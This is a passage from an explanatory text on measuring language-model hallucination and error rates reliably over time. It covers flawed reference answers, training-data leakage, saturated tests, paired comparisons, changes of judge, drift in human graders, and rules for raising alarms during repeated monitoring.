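The errors in the reference answers matter much more for better models. They hardly mattered in 2024, when GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions wrongly from memory. But if a model gets 2% of questions wrong and the reference answers are wrong for another 3%, the model will appear to get about 5% wrong.

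A random sample gives an estimate of the error rate but finds few errors to fix, only 28 in 1,000 here. lexEN's targeted review found 211 wrong labels in 363 flagged items, but it can't give an error rate for the whole set because those items weren't typical. A tester needs both kinds of review. A good place to start a targeted review is with items where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer.

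Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score without web search after each stage. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

| Stage | Questions left | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Remove questions that share a source or closely resemble others | 2,664 | 54.4% |
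| Remove questions whose publishers restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that leading models all answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The original set had many repetitive questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Fixing the answers and grading raised the score by 4.4 points, and removing easy questions then lowered it by 2.8, so the final score is close to the original.

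Accepting a range of numbers raised the score by 1.9 points even though the questions stayed the same, so each version of a test set has to include its grading rules. For a question whose reference answer is 8,282 UN volunteers, the new rule accepts 8,333, which the old one rejected. The ranges can be generous, though. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the new rule accepts any figure from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

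To find unclear grading rules, Haas and colleagues had the judge grade each response ten times. They then read the responses on which its verdicts varied most. The judge often had trouble grading answers that added extra information or listed several candidates. Under the revised rules, it ignores the extra information and treats a list of candidates as an abstention unless the model settles on one.

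Keeping only hard questions can raise the share of wrong reference answers in a test set. Models are usually marked wrong on questions with such answers, so a difficulty filter tends to keep them. In an invented set of 1,000 questions with 30 wrong reference answers, removing the 500 that leading models answer correctly could leave all 30, doubling the error rate from 3% to 6%. Test builders should therefore correct the reference answers before filtering. Haas and colleagues corrected theirs before their last filter, but they had also favoured hard questions at earlier stages.

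The filter may also have disadvantaged some models. It used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide which questions were hard. Compared with the old set, GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new one, Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 points lower, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher.

### Facts that change

The best protection is to ask questions whose answers shouldn't change. Wei and colleagues ruled out a question about a television character's partner, because a new season could change the answer, but allowed one about her partner in season 13. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) similarly limits its closed-book questions to fixed facts and facts with a date in the question, such as who was US president in 1995.

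The correct answer to a dated question can still change, for example when a statistics office revises its 2019 figure years later. Each item should therefore record the date someone last checked its answer. If older models give the reference answer and newer ones agree on a different one, the fact has probably changed. The tester can then make a new version of the test set that adds a date to the question or replaces it.

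For research tasks, the tester can have models search a saved collection of pages instead of the live web. This makes the test repeatable, but less like ordinary use.

### Leakage into training data

A model trained on the test questions and answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Bang and colleagues conclude that TruthfulQA is saturated because it has entered training data, and they also found wrong reference answers in the test set. Searching the training data for exact copies isn't enough, because it misses reworded and translated questions. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, cites research in which a 13-billion-parameter model trained on such questions matched GPT-4.

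lexEN includes a canary, a unique and improbable string of text. If a model reproduces it, the model has probably seen the file. But the absence of the string proves little, because someone may have copied the questions without it.

Another way to check for leakage is to compare scores on public and private questions. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models when it launched AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026. The correlation between the two net scores was 0.991, and models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If many models had memorised the public answers, they should have scored noticeably higher on those questions, so this is good evidence against widespread leakage.

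The average difference is more informative here than the correlation. If leakage had added ten points to every model's public score, the correlation would be the same, because it doesn't depend on the overall level of either score. But one model that gained 20 points from leakage would raise the average difference by only about 0.2, so a tester should also examine each model's gap.

The comparison also can't detect leakage that affects both groups. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the private questions to the company that runs it, which could keep them and train on them. Leakage could also go unnoticed if the public questions were harder to begin with, although assigning questions to the two groups at random makes this unlikely. The result covers only models available at launch, so the tester has to repeat the comparison for later models, which may have trained on the public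 questions.

### Saturation

How saturated a test set is depends on whether models can search, as well as on its questions. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as web search, while the best score without tools was 55.6%. The set can therefore still be used to measure recall, but hardly to distinguish between models that search.

Removing saturated questions, as Artificial Analysis did for AA-Omniscience v1.1, affects some scores more than others. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and 60 wrongly, and abstains on 40, and the tester then removes 500 of the questions the model answered correctly. The model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, its net score falls from 84 to 68, and its wrong answers rise from 6% to 12% of all questions. Its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, stays at 60% because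 the denominator excludes correct answers.

Vectara's summarisation test is an example of saturation. On 12 August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed 25 models with hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.9%, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. The rates came from 831 documents, and with that many documents a rate of 1% has a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.9%. Most of the differences at the top could therefore be due to chance. Later that year, Vectara replaced the test set because the leading models' scores had clustered together.

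| Model | Old set (831 documents) | New set (articles the model summarised, of over 7,700) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort) | Above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |

The models' ranking changed as well as their rates. gpt-oss-120b was slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the old set and far behind it on the new one. The old documents were short and came mostly from one collection of news stories. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) long, cover fields such as law and medicine, and include technical manuals. Rates were higher for long and complex articles, so the new material probably explains much of the change.

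But Vectara also changed the prompt and the rate's denominator at the same time. The new prompt forbids inference and limits a summary to 20% of the original's length. The old rate used only the documents that every model had summarised, whereas the new one uses whatever each model summarised, so hard articles that a model refuses don't count towards its rate. Vectara therefore also publishes answer rates, and its list of the best 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time. Running a few models on the old articles with the new prompt would have shown how much the prompt affected the results.

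The new articles are private, which protects them from leakage but also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

### Fresh items or frozen ones

HalluLens avoids leakage by generating new questions for every run, and Bang and colleagues report an average standard deviation of less than 1.01% over three runs. That is stable enough to separate a good model from a poor one, but if two models answer different sets and each score has a standard deviation of one point, a gap of less than about 2.8 points could be chance. Corrections to the reference answers also don't carry over, because each new set has its own errors.

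RIKER, the method Roig describes, avoids most label errors by creating the facts before the documents. A program fills a database with invented people, companies and contracts, then uses templates to write documents from it. The same sales agent can appear in a lease, a field report and a staff evaluation, so questions can require several documents. The program takes the correct answers from the database, and fixed rules grade the responses without a judge. To test for fabrication, some questions ask about people who aren't in any document or details a document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause.

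To test stability, Roig generated four sets of documents with the same settings. Overall accuracy varied by about 1.5 points for the two best of the four models tested and by 6.1 points for the weakest, and the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. Fabrication rates were sometimes less stable. The next table, published in December 2025, shows these rates for four sets of 150 questions about absent facts. Models answered each set eight times from the same supplied documents, without web search.

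| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.2% | 18.5% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.7% | 18.3% | 17.0% | 16.3% |

GLM-4.5 is clearly the best on every set. Qwen3-235B leads DeepSeek-V3.1 by 6.5 points on the first set but trails it slightly on the second, so a tester who generated new questions for each model could easily rank these two in the wrong order.

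Documents from templates are also simpler than real ones. Roig presents RIKER as a minimum standard. He says a system that fails on simulated documents will fail on real ones, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will succeed on real ones. He also warns that new documents give little protection if the generator doesn't vary them enough. A developer could train a model on the generator's output, and the model would then learn the format even if its training data didn't include the test.

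### Anchor, private and renewable items

A tester can combine frozen and fresh items by dividing the set into three parts. The sizes here are invented.

| Part | Items | Who can see them | In a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 300 | Other testers, so that they can reproduce results | Stay the same |
| Private | 300 | Only the tester and the models under test | Stay the same |
| Renewable | 400 | Anyone, once the tester has retired them | New items replace them |

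The anchor items make versions comparable, so they need answers that won't change and a wide range of difficulty, including some questions that current models fail. The private items show whether models have learned the anchors. The tester should assign items to the anchor and private sets at random, measure the gap in scores between the two sets at launch, and watch whether it grows. The renewable items can cover recent facts, harder questions and newly simulated documents.

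With 300 items in each part, the check for leakage could miss a leak that changes the error rate only slightly. For a model that gets about 10% of the questions wrong, the 95% margin of error for the difference between its error rates on the two parts is almost five percentage points. If the anchors do leak, the private items can replace them in later comparisons, because they have also stayed the same since the first version.

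## Comparing rates over time

If a model gets 12% of the anchor items wrong in March and its successor gets 10% wrong in June, the drop may be due to a better model, a different judge or search tool, or chance. To attribute the drop to the model, the tester has to keep everything else the same or measure the effect of any other changes.

### What can move a rate

The table lists the main causes of a change in the rate, apart from a deliberate switch to a new model, and what the tester should log for each run.

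| What can change | What to log |
|---|---|
| The model behind a product name | Exact version, the identifier that the provider's system returns, date and time of each request |
| Settings | Effort level, length limit, any other model that answered instead |
| Search tools and the live web | Whether search was on, which tool, the queries, copies of the pages opened |
| The prompt | Full text, including hidden instructions |
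| The judge | Version, instructions, every verdict |
| Human graders | Who graded each answer, when, and under which rules |
| The test set | Version number and file hashes |
| Chance | Number of runs, and every answer from each |

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including one that misrouted up to 16% of requests. In their small test, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change by the provider, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference could also have been due to chance.

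Changes to the web can also affect error rates. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded mistakes that chatbots made about false claims before it had published its own articles on them. Once such an article is online, a chatbot with web search can find it, so its error rate on those questions may fall even if the model is the same.

### The GPT-6 Astra launch figures

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post and found that the hallucination rates had changed twice in about a day.

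| Time (US Eastern) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact checkpoint (saved version of the model), the scaffold (the software around the model) and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Settings certainly affected another figure in the post, Sol's score on a cybersecurity test, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

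It is unclear from the explanation which of these causes moved the hallucination rates. Both models' rates fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, then returned to exactly where they had started, which looks more like a switch between two sets of results than noise. The comparison between the models also changed, since Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the first version and 4.7 times in the second.

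Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on the model gives almost no details about this test, not even the number of items. Without that number, readers cannot calculate a confidence interval. A rate of 4.2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8% to 6.3% if the test has 500 independent items, and about 3.7% to 4.8% if it has 5,000.

The post also states that each score is the highest the model achieved at any effort level. Picking the best of several results makes a model look better than it is, even if the effort level makes no difference. If a model's true error rate is 4% and a tester runs five independent tests of 500 questions each, the lowest of the five rates will be about 3% on average. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the effort level in advance or publishing the results for every level.

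### Pairing the same items

Suppose an invented model and its successor answer the same 1,000 closed-book questions, and wrong answers fall from 120 to 100.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 30 | 880 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The new model fixes 50 errors and makes 30 new ones, so the error rate falls by 2.0 points. The other 920 items cancel out, because both models did equally well on them. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 80 items that changed:

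standard error = √(fixed + newly wrong − (fixed − newly wrong)² ÷ n) ÷ n

With n = 1,000, this gives a standard error of 0.89 points. The 95% interval for the change is about −3.7 to −0.3 points, so the new model is probably better.

A tester who treated the two runs as unrelated would add the variances of the two rates and get an interval of about −4.7 to +0.7, which includes zero. That interval is too wide because hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so their errors overlap. Pairing removes this shared variation.

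The totals alone aren't enough to calculate the paired interval. In all three cases below, errors fall from 120 to 100.

| Errors fixed | Newly wrong | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | −2.9 to −1.1 |
| 50 | 30 | −3.7 to −0.3 |
| 120 | 100 | −4.9 to +0.9 |

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) similarly points out that a two-point gain can come from at least three patterns of change in the items. The pattern matters to users because someone who relies on the old model can adopt the new one without much worry in the first case, but in the third case they would meet 100 errors that the old model didn't make.

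Long answers need a different method because two models rarely make the same claims. The tester can bootstrap whole items, keeping both models' answers to each item together. The middle 95% of the resulting differences in error rate is the 95% confidence interval.

### Why item-level results must be kept

*The Moving Target*, a July 2026 audit by Fan, Li and colleagues, illustrates what a tester loses by saving only totals. It examined whether a model's score still holds for the next model in the same line. The researchers ran three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, all small open models, without web search on five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Each test had 200 fixed items and three prompt wordings.

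From one model generation to the next, scores moved up or down by 8.00 points on average. If the models hadn't changed, chance alone would have moved them by about 2.2 points. Newer models scored lower in 19 of the 40 comparisons. On TruthfulQA, Qwen's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7%. The audit therefore recommends that developers publish the exact checkpoint and test date with every score, and retest each new release.

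Every model answered the same items, but Fan and colleagues saved only the counts of right answers, so nobody can make a paired comparison or find out which questions Qwen began to get wrong. They had to calculate the 2.2-point figure as if the runs were independent, and they acknowledge that the real noise could be larger or smaller. When two models each score about 50% on 200 items, the margin of error for the difference is about ten points if calculated from the totals alone. If the two models' results differed on only a tenth of the items, pairing would cut it to about four. The team has since changed its software to save the result for each item.

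In July and August 2026, Xu and Wu (*What Aggregate Scores Miss*, 2026) gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 items from three public tests, running each item 50 times on each model. All runs used medium effort, with no web search reported. Xu and Wu published all 135,000 responses, along with the settings, the time of each request and the model identifier returned.

Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably changed only if its accuracy moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. They compared three pairs of models on three tests, and all nine comparisons contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. For example, accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the newer model was reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%. These shares would probably be lower on most tests, because they chose tests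 on which the models were often inconsistent.

Running each item once wouldn't have shown which items had changed. When Xu and Wu drew one response per item from each model, 396 results flipped between right and wrong across the nine comparisons, but only 207 matched a reliable change in the same direction. So in the 1,000-item example, the two-point fall is better evidence than the list of 30 newly wrong questions. The tester should run both models on those 30 several more times before investigating them.

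Saved answers also let a tester check whether the grading rule caused a change in score. On a test of following instructions, Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring but only 0.04 points below under looser scoring that allows small formatting errors. Sol had become worse at exact formatting, which matters if a program has to read the output but hardly matters if a person does.

### Bridge runs

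When the judge or the test set changes, the old and new rates are no longer comparable. The tester can connect them with a bridge run. For a new judge, the tester grades the same saved answers with both judges. For a new test set, the tester runs the same models on both sets, with the same settings and at about the same time.

In this invented series, the tester replaced the judge after June.

| Model released in | Error rate, old judge | Error rate, new judge |
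|---|---|---|
| March | 12% | 15% |
| June | 10% | 11% |
| September | Not graded | 10% |

Without the bridge run, the report would show 10% for both June and September, as if nothing had changed. The new judge's column shows a small fall, from 11% to 10%. A report should print both columns, and a chart should break the line where the judge changed. If the tester has saved all the old answers, the new judge can regrade them to extend the new series back to the beginning.

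An offset measured by bridging one model may not hold for the others. In this series, the new judge's rate was three points higher than the old judge's for the March model and one point higher for the June model, so September's rate under the old judge could have been 7% or 9%.

Offsets differ partly because a judge's effect depends on how many errors the answers contain. For example, the old judge might have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, and the new one 90% and 98%.

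| True error rate | Old judge reports | New judge reports | Offset, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.3% | 3.8% | −2.5 |
| 20% | 18.0% | 19.6% | +1.6 |

The new judge raises fewer false alarms, which lowers the good model's rate, and misses fewer errors, which raises the poor model's rate. An offset calculated from either model would shift the other's rate in the wrong direction.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured offsets for two real changes of judge by regrading about 1,500 chatbot answers and 1,500 summaries on a 0-to-1 scale. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the chatbots' average verbosity score by 0.072 but lowered their average correctness score by 0.008. Giving the original judge a stricter prompt lowered the chatbots' helpfulness score by 0.152 and the summaries' overall score by 0.230. Each change of judge therefore needs a separate offset for each criterion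 and each kind of text. A single offset cannot correct for a new test set either, since Vectara's new articles and prompt raised some models' rates far more than others'.

A provider may also update a judge without telling anyone, so the tester won't know that a bridge run is needed. Li suggests keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and regularly having the current judge regrade some of them. Since the answers and human grades stay the same, any change in the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades must come from the judge.

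This works only if the regrading is frequent enough. In one simulation, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and ran the monitor 60 times. With 200 fixed answers and one regrade for every five new answers, the monitor identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. With 50 fixed answers and one regrade for every 20 new answers, it identified the tested system as the cause in 48 of the 60 runs, because the false drop in the system's scores set off an alarm before the regrades had shown the change in the judge.

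### When human graders become stricter

Human standards can also drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, November 2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters can pick the better answer, call a tie or vote that both are bad. The study kept only votes on pairs of frozen models, meaning versions that their developers no longer changed. There were 1,260,967 such votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

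The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. These votes would have suggested that the models were getting worse, even though the pairs were the same.

Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise. It was almost as large after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, though they didn't have the prompts themselves. Unannounced changes to the models don't seem to explain it either, since it also appeared for models with published weights. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But voters still agreed about which model was better, since the stronger model's share of the votes that picked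 a winner didn't change during 2024. The most likely explanation is that people had got used to better models and expected more.

Frozen references removed most of the drift. For each of 18 models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly shift from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. For example, if people reject 15% of a model's answers in January and 22% in June, while rejections of the frozen models rise by six points, only one point of the seven-point rise is attributable to the model.

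These votes are over two years old, and a verdict of "both are bad" depends more on taste than a check on whether a reference exists. Graders' standards seem more likely to drift on borderline verdicts, such as whether a book on mindset supports advice that it only implies. Testers who use human graders can check for drift by mixing some previously graded answers into each new batch without labelling them. If the graders find more errors in those answers than before, their standard has changed. Chen and colleagues consider fixed prompts and answers a stricter reference than frozen models, which still receive new prompts.

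They also warn against removing all drift, because users' needs may really have grown. That warning applies to measures of satisfaction, but a tester measuring a fabrication rate wants the standard to stay the same.

### Repeated looks at the data

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, reports on ten weeks of asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Full Fact staff graded the answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

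Repeating the test daily is a good way to find such inconsistencies, which a single run would miss. But it doesn't make the test broader, because ten weeks of answers still cover only 22 questions. Full Fact says in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* that it will publish the results in full, which should let others make their own paired comparisons.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a tester compares rates once a month at the usual 5% significance level, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% even if nothing changes. With weekly checks it is 93%. Tracking several types of error on several tasks raises the chance further because it adds more comparisons.

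Li tested the common practice of running a significance test on the most recent results every time a new one arrives. On simulated data in which the judge never changed, this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of runs, compared with 3% for an "anytime-valid" test, which stays reliable however often someone checks the results.

Such a test works like a series of bets. Suppose a tester has estimated from long experience that a model's error rate is 10%, and starts with £1 to bet that it has risen to 20%. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.20 ÷ 0.10, or 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.89. If the error rate is still 10%, the bets neither make nor lose money on average, and the chance of the £1 ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore raise an alarm at £20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring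 continues. After 100 answers, the tester would have about £85 if 20 were wrong and about 3p if ten were wrong. The guarantee holds only if the tester draws each question at random and the 10% baseline is accurate.

### Rules for raising an alarm

For monthly tests, a simpler method is to divide the 5% by the number of planned comparisons. With 12 comparisons, a change has to be significant at about the 0.4% level. The two-point fall in the 1,000-item example would not meet this threshold, because a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good. The fall would be convincing if only one comparison had been planned.

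The tester should write the rule down before the first run. An invented rule for a monthly test might be:

1. Compare each run with a fixed baseline run, not with the previous month. A rise of half a point a month might never look significant from one month to the next, but it adds up to six points in a year.
2. Raise an alarm if the rise is significant at the 0.4% level and is at least one percentage point, so that a very large test doesn't sound the alarm over a trivial change.
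3. Repeat the run before acting on the alarm.

The right threshold for a task depends on how much harm an error can do. Chishti and colleagues warn that strict thresholds may cause too many false alarms while lenient ones may hide serious declines, and they admit that they set their own by intuition. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) point out in *RADE* that an average gives equal weight to a badly reworded note and an unauthorised action on a customer's account. Tests of more dangerous errors should have stricter thresholds, even if these cause more false alarms.

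Some changes should trigger a new run even if none is scheduled. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists a new provider or model version, a new prompt template, a change in how the system ranks search results, and a major update to its documents. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a way to detect changes that a provider doesn't announce. They request a single token and test whether the model's average probabilities for it have shifted. This check can detect a single step of extra training and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It doesn't measure whether the error rate has changed, so a detected shift is a reason to run the full test.

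After an alarm, the tester can narrow down the cause by repeating parts of the test. An open-weight model helps because the tester can run it on their own computers, where no provider can alter it.

| What to repeat | What to suspect if the rate has moved |
|---|---|
| The current judge regrades saved answers | The judge |
| People regrade saved answers, unmarked among new ones | The graders' standard |
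| An open-weight model answers the items again without search | The prompt, the test files or the testing software |
| The same open-weight model answers again with live search | The search tool or the web |

If none of these rates has changed and a repeat run triggers the alarm again, the most likely cause is a change in the tested model or in how its provider runs it.
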